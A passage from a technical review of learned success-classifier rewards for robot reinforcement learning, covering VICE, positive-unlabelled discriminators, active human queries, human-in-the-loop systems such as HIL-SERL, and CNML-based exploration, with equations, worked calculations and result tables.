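Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, observed this with a simulated arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object. They used generative adversarial imitation learning, a 2016 method that has the same training loop as VICE but uses complete demonstrations instead of success examples. Throughout training, the discriminator classified the demonstrations it had trained on as expert behaviour, but it did so for fewer and fewer of the held-out demonstrations from the same expert.

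A discriminator from a finished training run also makes a poor success detector. The threshold of 0.85 that Johannsmeier and Narang used with their fixed classifier would reject every true success once $a$ exceeded 0.18.

### Keeping the discriminator from winning too easily

At the start of training, the labels are correct but the discriminator's task is too easy. The policy's states look nothing like the examples, so the discriminator can score them all near zero, which makes the reward effectively sparse, as with a sharp fixed classifier. Li and colleagues relate this to a known problem with generative adversarial networks, where a perfect discriminator gives the generator no direction for improvement.

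Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Improving Robots*, also note that telling goal states from other states is easier than reaching them, especially early on. They consider it critical to regularise the discriminator, which means restricting it so that its output changes more gradually. Three methods are common:

- Mixup trains the discriminator on blends of two inputs. A blend of 70 per cent success image and 30 per cent policy image has the label 0.7, so the discriminator learns intermediate scores.
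- A gradient penalty adds to the loss when the output changes too steeply or too little as the input changes.
- Spectral normalisation limits how strongly each layer of the network can amplify a difference between two inputs.

In *REBOOT*, Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues (2023) found mixup and a gradient penalty essential for using VICE with images. They say such methods commonly suffer from instability and from mode collapse, in which the policy settles on too narrow a range of behaviour. Their four-fingered, 16-joint robot hand had to turn objects in its palm to match a target pose. With 400 success images per task, it learned to turn a three-pronged object with an 80 per cent success rate. The original pusher task used 10,000 images, so 400 is far fewer, though still a lot to collect.

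They also reused data from earlier tasks, which roughly halved the training time. The old data showed other objects or poses, so the new task's discriminator would have given almost all of it a negligible reward. They therefore kept the rewards that each earlier task's own discriminator had assigned.

Sharma and colleagues used VICE on a real robot arm for four tasks, including hanging a cloth on a hook and inserting a peg. They used the last states of a few demonstrations as success examples. Practice raised the success rate by 30 to 70 per cent over a policy that only imitated the demonstrations. But the robot also trained on the demonstrated actions and practised undoing each task, so the gain does not come from the discriminator alone.

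Orsini and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these techniques, training more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks. They studied imitation from full demonstrations, so their results apply only indirectly to success examples. Spectral normalisation did best overall, but dropout and weight decay, two ordinary methods from supervised learning, came close. Regularisation made little or no difference on the four easiest tasks, so tests on easy tasks can hide the problem.

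They also tested including the policy term $\pi(a \mid s)$ in the discriminator, as VICE and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning do. This significantly lowered performance, mainly because the term worked badly with an off-policy algorithm. So although the derivation of VICE depends on the term, it is not necessarily useful in practice.

Arulkumaran and Lillrank question more generally whether the policy's own behaviour should be treated as bad. The most consistent of the newer imitation methods they tested has no adversarial discriminator. It rewards the agent for resembling the expert and can also penalise it for resembling its own past behaviour. When they tuned the method automatically on four simulated walking and running tasks, the best settings for two of the tasks left out the penalty. They recommend trying non-adversarial methods first.

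### Treating the policy's states as unlabelled

Xu and Denil argue that the underlying problem is the labels, which regularisation does not fix. The policy's states include both successes and failures, and nobody knows which are which. They therefore treat these states as unlabelled and use positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier when only positive labels are available.

Let $\eta$ be the fraction of policy states that are successes. If the discriminator labels all policy states as failures, its average loss on them has two parts, a fraction $\eta$ from successes with the wrong label and a fraction $1-\eta$ from real failures. The examples show what successes look like, so they can be used to estimate the first part and subtract it. This leaves the loss on the real failures:

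$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fail}}[-\log(1-D)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ex}}[-\log(1-D)].$$

The full loss adds the usual term for the examples, $\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ex}}[-\log D]$. No state needs a failure label.

If $\eta$ equals the true fraction $a$, the wrong labels cancel and successes score 1 at every stage of training. If $\eta$ is lower than $a$, some of the wrong labels remain and the best score for a success is $\eta/a$. If $\eta$ is higher than $a$, the method subtracts too much, so the estimated loss on failures can become negative and a flexible network can lower it without limit. Xu and Denil stop the estimate from falling below a small negative value, but the discriminator can then give some real failures high scores without increasing its loss.

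| True fraction of successes $a$ | Policy states labelled as failures | Unlabelled, $\eta = a$ | Unlabelled, $\eta$ fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1 | 1, but failures may also score high |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

Xu and Denil acknowledge that the true fraction rises as the policy improves, but they kept $\eta$ fixed throughout training. In the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. Lower values led the discriminator to classify everything as failure, and higher values led it to classify everything as success. According to the last row of the table, a fixed value of 0.5 is no better than labelling every policy state as a failure. Early failures in the replay buffer may have kept $a$ low enough for the method to work.

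They compared the two kinds of label on three simulated tasks, with five trials each. They used 50 demonstrations for two of the tasks and 200 for the third, stacking one cube on another. On a simple walking task, every method came close to the expert. On the lifting task, the ordinary discriminator failed completely without heavy regularisation. With heavy regularisation, the agent learned, but the positive-unlabelled version learned faster and ended close to the expert. On the stacking task, the ordinary discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The positive-unlabelled version did much better but did not reach the best possible performance. Both versions used the same regularisation, so the change in the loss explains the difference.

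Xu and Denil also used the method to decide when to trust a separately learned reward model. They used the reward model's training states as positive examples, and gave the agent the predicted reward only in states that the discriminator classified as similar to these examples. Without this check, the stacking policy learned to block the camera's view of the cubes with the arm, and the lifting policy earned high rewards after dropping the object out of sight. Taking the lowest prediction of several reward models did not solve the problem. With the check, the lifting policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

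### Later tests of positive-unlabelled rewards

In the broader comparison by Orsini and colleagues, positive-unlabelled learning performed worse overall than spectral normalisation, but better on the two tasks with human demonstrations. An $\eta$ of 0.7, higher than the 0.5 that Xu and Denil preferred, worked well on most tasks. The method also needed a discriminator learning rate at least 100 times lower than the agent's. Unsuitable settings may therefore explain part of its disadvantage.

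Other researchers have applied the idea to data recorded in advance. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the same loss, again with $\eta$ at 0.5. A fixed value is easier to justify here because the recorded data do not change as the policy improves. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) uses positive-unlabelled learning only as a first step, to find recorded states that are very probably failures. It then trains a second classifier on these "safe" negatives with ordinary labels.

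The examples can be unreliable too. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) reverses the roles by treating the demonstrations as an unlabelled mixture of good and poor behaviour, and the agent's own behaviour as the labelled class. The method outperformed its competitors when the demonstrations were imperfect, but it again assumes that all of the agent's behaviour belongs to one class.

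For success examples, the most direct comparison is by Eysenbach and colleagues. Their method, explained in a later section, learns no separate reward, and it outperformed VICE and two positive-unlabelled methods, including that of Xu and Denil. It also solved tasks on which all three failed, such as picking up a hammer and knocking in a nail, so correcting the labels was evidently not enough for these tasks.

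### Policy negatives with correct labels

A fixed classifier avoids wrong labels if a person chooses its failure examples carefully. Johannsmeier and Narang collected about 1,500 success images and about 3,000 failure images for each assembly task before training. They deliberately included near misses, such as a memory module partly inserted or touching the wrong slot. *SERL* includes VICE in its software, but its experiments used fixed classifiers or a reward based on the robot's position.

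However, near misses collected in advance may not resemble a trained policy's failures. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) studied automatic success monitors while policies were being trained on the true outcome. As the policies improved, the monitors accepted fewer failures but a larger share of those that remained. Suppose a policy fails 80 times in 100 attempts and the monitor accepts 8 of the failures. If a better policy fails only 10 times in 100 and the monitor accepts 4, the monitor makes half as many mistakes but misses 40 per cent of failures instead of 10 per cent. A classifier therefore also needs examples from the improved policy.

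Luo and colleagues combined such examples with correct labels in the drawer task from the previous section. They trained a success classifier on runs that included the behaviour of policies optimised against learned rewards, then froze the classifier. Across six training runs with this classifier as the reward, the success rate rose by an average of 15.8 percentage points, and the robot did not open the wrong drawer more often. Multiplying the Robometer score by the classifier's output worked about as well, with 7.1 points more success and 4.4 points fewer wrong-drawer failures than Robometer alone. The labels came from the simulator's record of which drawer was open. On a real robot, a person would usually have to provide them.

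## Human labels during training on real robots

A simulator can label every state a policy reaches, but on a real robot a person has to do the labeling, and one training run can produce tens of thousands of images. Singh and colleagues reduced the work to a few dozen labels. Their program periodically shows the user one image from the robot's recent experience, and the user says whether the task is complete in it.

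### Which image to ask about

The basic method is called reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ). It begins with a classifier trained on a small labelled set and uses $\log p$ as the reward. Each query has three steps:

1. The program searches the states visited since the last query for the one with the highest success probability.
2. The user looks at that image and answers yes or no.
3. The program adds the image and the answer to the training set and trains the classifier further.

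The program recomputes the reward whenever it draws a step from the replay buffer, so an answer also changes the rewards for old experience.

A more common rule is to query the example the classifier is least sure of, where $p$ is closest to 0.5. Singh and colleagues tried this and found that it did not work well. It suits a classifier that has to be accurate everywhere, whereas they needed to stop the policy from exploiting false positives. Suppose the arm hides the coaster from the camera and the classifier gives that image 0.98, while a mug halfway onto the coaster scores 0.5. The policy will favor hiding the coaster, because the reward is −0.02 rather than −0.69. Under the uncertainty rule, the user would label the half-placed mug first and the hidden coaster almost last. The user labels the hidden coaster first if queries go to the highest-probability example, and the "no" becomes a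 failure example of the kind the classifier lacked.

A "yes" is also useful, because successes are much rarer than failures early in training. But the rule will almost never find a real success that the classifier scores low. That may be acceptable, because Huang and colleagues found missed successes less harmful than false rewards.

### VICE from stored experience

RAQ trains its classifier on very few of the states the robot visits. VICE uses all of them, but its original version needed millions of fresh samples. It also needed an action with every success example, which is a problem when the examples are photographs, because a photograph does not include an action.

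Singh and colleagues made three changes. They trained the policy with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that also rewards varied actions. They drew the discriminator's failure examples from the replay buffer, which contains steps from older policies. In principle each old step needs a weight to correct for the change in policy, but they left the weights out, as Kostrikov and colleagues had done in imitation learning. Finally, because the success images came without actions, they drew an action $a^E$ for each success image $s^E$ from the current policy, $\pi(a \mid s^E)$. They argue that training still converges to the same point as it would with real actions, because by then the policy acts as the expert would. The reward is $\log p_\theta$, which here depends only on the image.

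The full method, VICE-RAQ, adds queries to this version of VICE. A "yes" adds the image to the success examples, but a "no" changes nothing because VICE already treats every visited state as a failure. The queries therefore serve a different purpose than in RAQ. They supply new success examples from the robot's own behaviour, while the policy negatives deal with false positives.

An image confirmed as a success also stays in the replay buffer as a failure example, but this has little effect on how the discriminator classifies that image. With 100 success examples and 19,000 stored steps, a discriminator trained on equal samples from both sets gets the image labelled as a success 190 times as often as labelled as a failure. Similar successes that nobody has labelled still count only as failures.

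### Smoothing with mixup

Singh and colleagues also smoothed the classifier with mixup, the method from the previous section that trains on blended images. For two images $s_i$ and $s_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, the blend is

$$\tilde s = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda)s_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha).$$

They set $\alpha$ to 1, which makes every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. A larger $\alpha$ gives more blends close to half and half.

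Mixup encourages the classifier to learn a smoother function, but it doesn't ensure that a mug halfway to the coaster gets a middling score, because the average of two photographs shows two faint mugs rather than one mug in between. If the state were simply the mug's distance from the coaster, blending a success at 0 centimetres with a failure at 10 would give a label of 0.8 at 2 centimetres and 0.5 at 5, and the classifier would learn a steady slope. In simulation, mixup greatly helped with opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly worsened the results for pushing a mug.

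### Results on a real arm

In the simulated comparison, each method had 10 success images per task and five training runs. All five policies trained using VICE with queries opened the door in nearly every attempt. VICE alone and queries alone each succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

The real arm had seven joints, and the policy saw only the camera image, without the joint angles or the position of the gripper. The user supplied 80 success examples for each task. The success rates come from 10 trials per task:

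| Task | VICE with queries | Queries alone | VICE alone | Fixed classifier | Queries | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 25 | 1.5 hours |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50 | 4 hours |
| Placing a book on a shelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 75 | 3 hours |

The fixed classifier failed on all three tasks, and only the combination of VICE and queries worked on all of them. Ten trials are enough to distinguish a success rate of 100 per cent from 0, but they are weak evidence for a difference between 100 and 60. A policy with a true success rate of 75 per cent would succeed in all ten trials about once in 18 such tests. Queries alone did better than VICE alone at pushing but worse at the bookshelf. Since both methods varied so much between runs in simulation, that reversal may be partly luck.

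The labelling effort was small. The user answered a question every two and a half to five minutes and labelled less than half a per cent of the states the robot visited. Singh and colleagues report that the simulated experiments of Christiano and colleagues used about 1,000 human comparisons. Singh and colleagues still consider some 50 queries per run a burden, and suggest that a better measure of the classifier's uncertainty could reduce the number.

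The draping task also had a baseline whose policy observed only the gripper's position and whose reward depended on the gripper's straight-line distance to a goal position. The arm learned to move the gripper straight to that position, but the cloth did not end up draped over the box because no straight-line movement can do this task. The baseline lacked both a camera and a reward for the state of the cloth, so it does not show how much each omission mattered. Adding only a camera would not have been enough, because the straight movement would still have earned the most reward.

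### Labelling before training instead

Later systems went back to doing most of the labelling before training and gave the robot other kinds of help. *SERL* begins with 20 demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the task. Half of every training batch comes from these demonstrations and half from the robot's own experience. With a fixed classifier as the reward, the robot learned to press a cable into a clip in 31 minutes. It learned to move an object from one bin to another and back in a total of 105 minutes for two policies. A third task, inserting a component into a circuit board, took 20 minutes, but its reward came from the gripper's position, so the result is not evidence about learned rewards. The robot succeeded in all 100 trials of each task.

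*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* presents HIL-SERL, the successor to this system. Its main addition is a human operator who watches the robot during training and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or makes a mistake. The program stores these corrections with the demonstrations, so it samples them often. The operator corrects frequently at first and less as the policy improves. The operator should avoid long takeovers that end in success, because they make the value estimates too high.

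The HIL-SERL classifier typically learns from 200 success images and 1,000 failure images. Collecting them takes about five minutes, or roughly ten runs through the task. If the classifier makes recognisable mistakes, the researchers collect more examples of that kind. Most tasks then took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, although fitting a timing belt with two arms took 6 hours. The policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each individual task.

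The more recent PAKT system, from Johannsmeier and Narang, keeps HIL-SERL's learning algorithm and frozen classifier but uses more labels. The operator holds down a button while the task is complete, and every frame from that time becomes a success example. Researchers call the near misses among the failure examples hard negatives. The operator also corrects the robot by pushing the arm directly instead of using a 3D mouse.

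| Method | Images labelled before training | Answers during training | Demonstrations | Corrections | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICE with queries | 80 successes | 25–75 | None | No | 100% of 10 trials |
| SERL | Successes and failures | None | 20 | No | 100% of 100 trials |
| HIL-SERL | About 200 successes and 1,000 failures | None | 20–30 | Yes | 100% of 100 trials |
| PAKT | About 1,500 successes and 3,000 failures | None | 20 | Yes | 98–100% of 100 trials |

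The number of labels is a poor measure of human effort, because a person can label hundreds of similar frames from one recording with one press of a button. In PAKT's experiments, all 20 demonstrations for a task took two and a half to four minutes. Supervision takes far longer, since the operator has to watch the robot for as long as it may need correcting. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a "human bottleneck", because fatigue and cost limit how long training can last. Answering a query every few minutes takes much less effort than supervising the robot.

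The newer systems learn harder tasks, such as inserting a memory module into a computer, in similar or less time. But the tasks, vision networks and learning algorithms differ from those of 2019, so the training times do not show which way of labelling is more efficient.

### Why the frozen classifiers worked

A fixed classifier failed on every task in 2019, but the same basic design now supports success rates near 100 per cent. Test accuracy alone does not explain the improvement. HIL-SERL's classifier for the memory module was 97 per cent accurate, and an episode could last 100 steps. If 3 per cent of failure images triggered the reward at random, 95 per cent of full-length failed episodes would contain at least one false reward. The trained policy never failed in 100 trials, so the classifier's mistakes must have been much rarer during training or limited to images the robot seldom produced.

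The demonstrations probably helped keep the robot away from such images. The policy starts out near the paths people took when performing the task, and the classifier's training images come from similar paths. The robot also began each memory-module episode within an area a few centimetres wide, and the operator could intervene if it wandered off. An arm that searches freely for reward has many more chances to find a strange pose that fools the classifier. Hard negatives protect against a different error, which is mistaking a near miss at the end of an ordinary attempt for success. Johannsmeier and Narang say that these examples make the reward considerably more reliable, but their ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, varied the controller and the method of correction, not the classifier's training set.

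### Retraining from confirmations

A classifier frozen before training can go out of date when the scene changes, as it did when Zhang and colleagues changed the lighting. Their system, EvoHIL, therefore collects labels during training. The operator confirms each success they see, and the program retrains the classifier with the confirmed frames as successes and all other frames as provisional failures. An unconfirmed frame stays a failure example even if the classifier scored it as a success, so the classifier's mistakes never become success labels that would reinforce them.

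Other safeguards limit false positives and sudden changes. Without a confirmation, the robot receives a reward only if the classifier's output stays above 0.95 for two consecutive frames. The program accepts a retrained classifier only if its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, exceeds 92 per cent on held-out labels. It then moves the working classifier only a tenth of the way towards the new one.

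The method has a weakness that active queries avoid. In RAQ, a "no" is a person's judgement of a particular image, while here silence counts as a "no". Zhang and colleagues write the probability of a confirmation $C$ for an image $o$ as

$$\Pr(C=1 \mid o) = q(o)\,\Pr(Y=1 \mid o),$$

where $Y=1$ means that the task is complete and $q(o)$ is the chance that the operator confirms a success that looks like this. If the operator confirms 90 per cent of successes in good light but only 45 per cent in dim light, the classifier will learn to score the same finished task half as high in dim light. The program also leaves stored rewards as they are, so a false reward from before an update stays in the replay buffer.

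In one test, a robot learned to push a piece of candy while the scene changed twice. The retrained classifier's agreement with the operator's labels dipped after each change and ended at about 96 per cent. The original classifier's agreement fell to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The comparison comes from a single training run and is biased towards the retrained classifier, because the test frames came from the same pool of labels it learned from.

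### How much the reward contributes

HIL-SERL's ablations come closest to separating the reward from the human help. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Training | Memory module | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, no human data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward and 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| Imitation of human data, no reward | 29 | 41 | 46 |
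| Full system | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the reward alone, the robot learned nothing. The classifier may still have been accurate, because a robot that never completes the task by chance would learn nothing even from a perfect sparse reward. Demonstrations were enough for flipping, where an operator can hardly correct the movement in mid-air. For the other two tasks, corrections made a large difference, even though the version without them had about ten times as many demonstrations.

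The policies in the imitation row learned to copy human demonstrations and corrections, not to maximise a reward. For the memory module and the dashboard, they received about as much of this data as the full system but succeeded less than half the time. Across all the tasks, imitation averaged a success rate of 49.7 per cent and took 9.6 seconds per successful attempt, compared with 100 per cent and 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL. The human data was enough for the robot to succeed sometimes, and the reward let it improve on what people had shown it. *HiL-ResRL* (2026), which trains small adjustments to an existing imitation policy, also had a clearly higher success rate with human interventions than without them.

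Neither comparison measures how much the classifier's errors hurt performance. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same system once with the classifier and once with the true outcome. Some indirect evidence suggests that a learned reward is not essential. HIL-SERL's robot learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower with a reward that a person assigned at the end of each episode, and it too succeeded in all 100 trials. *SLOPE* (2026) also uses HIL-SERL's training procedure but replaces the classifier with an operator's verdict. In these systems, the classifier mainly saves a person from judging every attempt.

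Parts of the system unrelated to rewards can matter as much. Johannsmeier and Narang repeated HIL-SERL's memory-module task on their own robot and got an average success rate of 88 per cent over five training runs. Replacing only the controller, the software that turns the policy's commands into joint torques, raised it to 99 per cent. In a single run of another task, inserting a metal bar that conducts power, the same change raised success from 85 to 98 per cent. Correcting the arm by hand instead of with the 3D mouse then left success about the same but reduced interventions by a further 34 to 64 per cent. One operator did all the demonstrations and corrections and knew which version was in use, so the reduction might be smaller or larger with other people.

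Newer methods also treat a correction as a sign that the robot was acting badly. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the value estimates of up to ten actions before each takeover, until those actions rank below what a policy trained on successful human behaviour would have done. The operator can also mark a state as beyond recovery. On five real tasks, the robot reached 90 per cent success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. Because corrections now provide some of the feedback that the reward would otherwise provide, the contributions of the two are harder to separate.

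It also makes the operator's timing important. *GAINS* (2026) points out that real interventions are often delayed, inconsistent or noisy. The robot in *ReF-HIL* acts ten times a second, so if the operator takes over more than a second after a mistake, the program penalises ten later actions instead of the mistake.

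## Classifiers that express uncertainty and guide exploration

With demonstrations and corrections, a robot can skip most of the search for its first success. Without them, the success classifier has to guide the agent to the goal as well as recognise it, but a classifier can score every visited state correctly and still give the agent no direction, or the wrong one.

### Flat rewards and false slopes

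Li and colleagues illustrate both failures in a zigzag maze. The agent starts in the top left corner, the success examples lie in the bottom right corner, and an S-shaped corridor connects the two. Early in training the agent has not reached the goal, so every state it has visited is a failure. A standard classifier trained until its loss stops falling scores them all near zero. Its boundary between failure and success can lie anywhere in the unexplored space between the visited states and the success examples, and the agent receives almost no reward for approaching that boundary.

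The usual remedy is to smooth the classifier with weight decay, which penalises large weights in the network, or early stopping, which ends training before the fit is complete. The scores then rise gradually as states get closer to the examples, but closeness is measured in a straight line, through the walls. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021), an account by the same researchers, reports that states just across the wall from the goal receive relatively high rewards, so the agent settles there and never explores beyond the final wall.

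A small calculation reproduces the effect in the U-shaped corridor. Suppose the agent has visited each of the first three cells, (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0), 98 times, and the user has supplied ten success examples, all in the goal cell (0,2). The classifier's only inputs are the coordinates:

$$g(x,y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bx+cy)}}.$$

Successes and failures carry equal total weight in the loss. Without a penalty, the scores of the three visited cells approach zero. With a weight-decay penalty of $0.05(b^2+c^2)$, the best fit is about $a=-1.27$, $b=-0.53$ and $c=1.50$. The start then scores 0.22, and the next three cells on the route score 0.14, 0.09 and 0.05. The agent does not enter a cell that scores higher than the start until its fifth move.

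Retraining on new visits, as VICE does, cannot reverse this slope. All the examples have $x=0$, so any failure farther to the right pushes $b$ below zero. A neural network can fit more complicated shapes than this formula, but in the zigzag maze VICE also learned a reward that favoured positions with coordinates close to the goal's, and the agent got stuck. According to Robohub, earlier successes with classifier rewards, such as pushing mugs and placing fabric, were mostly on short tasks in which the robot needed little exploration to find the goal.

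### Fitting the classifier twice

The trouble with the converged classifier is overconfidence. It gives a state a score near zero even if the agent has passed through only once and has tried nothing from there. Li and colleagues replace it with conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML), a way of classifying that stays near 50:50 on inputs unlike the training data. To score a state $s$, CNML works as follows:

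1. Add $s$ to the training data with the label 1, fit the classifier again, and record the probability it now gives to label 1 at $s$.
2. Add $s$ with the label 0 instead, fit again, and record the probability of label 0 at $s$.
3. Divide the first probability by the sum of the two.

With $\theta_1$ and $\theta_0$ for the parameters of the two fitted classifiers, the reward is

$$r(s) = \frac{p_{\theta_1}(e=1\mid s)}{p_{\theta_1}(e=1\mid s)+p_{\theta_0}(e=0\mid s)}.$$

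If nothing in the data resembles $s$, the classifier can fit either label perfectly, and the reward is $1/(1+1)=0.5$. If $s$ lies among many failures, adding it as a success barely changes the fit. The probability of success might reach only 0.01 when $s$ is added as a success, while the probability of failure stays close to 1 when $s$ is added as a failure, which gives a reward of about 0.01.

The division in the third step comes from a rule about worst cases. Compare a prediction $q$ with a classifier that already knew the true label $y$ of the new point when it was fitted. The regret is how much worse $q$ does:

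$$\log p_{\theta_y}(y\mid s) - \log q(y).$$

The two predicted probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the regret for one label raises it for the other. The worst-case regret is therefore smallest when the two regrets are equal, which happens when $q(y)$ is proportional to $p_{\theta_y}(y\mid s)$, as in the formula above. Zhou and Levine (2020), in *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, trace this optimality to the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest code for the data. The guarantee applies to predicting labels, not to how quickly an agent that uses the prediction as a reward will find the goal.

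### Visit counts as a special case

When the classifier has a separate parameter for each state, as in a table, CNML reduces to counting. Let $G$ be the number of success examples in a state and $N$ the number of times the policy has visited it. The best-fitting probability of success is $G/(G+N)$, the share of successes among the state's labels.

Adding one more success raises the total to $N+G+1$ labels, of which $G+1$ are successes, so the classifier gives label 1 a probability of $(G+1)/(N+G+1)$. Adding one more failure instead gives label 0 a probability of $(N+1)/(N+G+1)$. The denominators cancel in the division:

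$$r(s)=\frac{G+1}{(G+1)+(N+1)}=\frac{G+1}{N+G+2}.$$

For a state without examples, the reward is $1/(N+2)$, which falls with every visit, like an exploration bonus. The table compares this reward with the smoothed classifier on the same corridor data.

| Cell | Visits | Success examples | Classifier with weight decay | CNML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), the start | 98 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| (1,0) | 98 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
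| (2,0) | 98 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| (3,0) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| (3,1) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| (3,2) | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| (2,2) | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| (1,2) | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| (0,2), the goal | 0 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The smoothed classifier gives its lowest score to (3,0), the next cell on the route. CNML gives that cell 50 times the reward of the cells behind it, so the agent has a reason to step into it. As visits to (3,0) accumulate, its reward falls and (3,1) becomes more attractive, which leads the agent around the wall without a map.

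The comparison is not quite fair, because the counting formula treats every cell separately while the other classifier relates cells through their coordinates. Counting also can't guide the agent beyond the explored area, because every unseen cell scores 0.5. Li and colleagues expect a neural network to provide some guidance there. If states near the goal have similar inputs to the success examples, an unvisited state near the goal should score above 0.5, and an unvisited state elsewhere should score closer to 0.5. But similar inputs also misled the smoothed classifier. Under CNML, though, a dead end stops attracting the agent after enough visits.

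### The falling reward at the goal

A drawback of this formula is that the goal's score falls each time the agent reaches it. With ten examples, the goal scores 11/12, or 0.92, before any visits. After ten visits it scores 11/22, or 0.5, the same as a cell the agent has never seen, and after 98 visits it scores 0.1. The goal scores lower than an unseen cell as soon as the visits outnumber the examples. In a maze with an unexplored side branch, an agent that had just mastered the task would then get more reward by leaving the goal to explore the branch.

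The goal still scores higher than an ordinary cell with the same number of visits. At 98 visits each, its score is ten times as high. It falls to the score of a cell visited $M$ times only when the agent has visited the goal $11M+10$ times, which is 1,088 visits when $M$ is 98.

In practice Li and colleagues do not fit the classifier to every visit. For each round they draw equal numbers of states from the success examples and the replay buffer, 2,048 in total. Suppose all the examples lie in the goal cell and a fraction $a$ of the buffer's states do too. In the sample, $G$ is 1,024 and $N$ is about $1{,}024a$, so the goal scores

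$$\frac{1025}{1026+1024a}\approx\frac{1}{1+a}.$$

VICE's state-only discriminator gives this score to a success, and the score never drops below that of an unseen cell, no matter how long training lasts.

Balanced sampling therefore fixes the decline in the simplest case, but not when there are several ways to succeed. If the examples are spread evenly over ten cells and half of the buffer's states lie in just one of them, that cell scores about 0.17, while the other nine score 0.99. The reward then draws the agent away from the successful state it has learned to reach, as with the two book slots under VICE.

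The sample also misses rare states. A full replay buffer in these experiments holds 500,000 steps. A cell visited in 98 of them would be absent from about 82 per cent of the samples and would then score 0.5, as if it were new, instead of 0.01. The bonus for such a cell may never fade. These figures come from applying the counting formula to the sample. A neural network would probably give a lower score to a rare state that resembles familiar ones.

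### A faster approximation

Exact CNML requires two complete rounds of training for every state it scores, which took 15 to 21 seconds per state on one graphics processor. Each epoch in these experiments has 1,000 environment steps, so scoring one epoch would take four to six hours. Robohub estimates that training a single agent would take over a month.

Zhou and Levine had already proposed a faster version, which uses approximate Bayesian inference to summarise the training data as a distribution over the classifier's parameters. According to Robohub, it often scaled poorly on the problems in the MURAL experiments. MURAL instead uses meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly. This relies on the fitting problems being nearly identical, since each has the same data plus one point.

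From $n$ data points, the program builds $2n$ practice tasks. Each task is to fit the whole dataset $\mathcal D$ plus a copy of one point $x_i$ with a proposed label $y'$, which is 0 in one task and 1 in another. Meta-training then looks for starting parameters $\theta$ from which a single step of gradient descent,

$$\theta' = \theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal L\bigl(\mathcal D\cup(x_i,y'),\,\theta\bigr),$$

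gives a low loss $\mathcal L$ on the same task, where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. To score a new state, the program takes one such step with the label 1 and another with the label 0, both from $\theta$, and divides as before. It repeats the meta-training after every epoch, starting from the previous parameters.

| | Ordinary classifier | Meta-learned CNML | Exact CNML |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, mazes | 0.0004 s | 0.0090 s | 15.2 s |
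| One state, other tasks | 0.0004–0.0005 s | 0.0081–0.0094 s | 17.3–20.7 s |
| One epoch, mazes | 23.5 s | 39.1 s | 4 h 14 min |
| One epoch, other tasks | 19.8–48.4 s | 38.5–73.7 s | 4 h 48 min–5 h 45 min |

The approximation scores a state about 1,600 to 2,300 times faster than exact CNML, but is still about 20 times slower than an ordinary classifier. Robohub's 400-fold speed-up corresponds to whole epochs, which include work the approximation does not shorten. Li and colleagues extrapolated the epoch times for exact CNML from the time per state.

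Two further adjustments help a single step to work. With 2,048 data points and batches of 32, only one batch in 64 would contain the state in question, so the program puts that state in every batch and reduces its weight to compensate. It also weights the other data by how close they are to the state:

$$K(x,s)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{2.3}{\lambda}\,\lVert x-s\rVert\right).$$

The weight falls to a tenth at a distance of $\lambda$ and to a hundredth at $2\lambda$. In the zigzag maze, one gradient step gave rewards that resembled the exact ones in the visited areas, and more steps brought them closer.

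### How MURAL performed

Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks, with 150 success examples per task and five training runs per method. Two tasks were a zigzag maze and a spiral maze. In three more, a robot arm had to push a puck, open a door, or pick up a ball and raise it to a point high above the table. In the last two, the four-legged ant had to cross a maze, and a robot hand with 16 joints had to move an object on a table.

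They compared it with several other rewards. One came from VICE, which uses a standard classifier. A second version of VICE added a novelty bonus, based on exact visit counts in the mazes and, in the arm and hand tasks, on the error of a network that predicts poorly on unfamiliar states. Two other baselines encouraged exploration, one through curiosity and the other through estimates of how densely the agent had covered each region. Dynamical distance learning, which a later section explains, used a learned estimate of the number of steps to the true goal. The last two were the sparse reward and the straight-line (Euclidean) distance to the goal.

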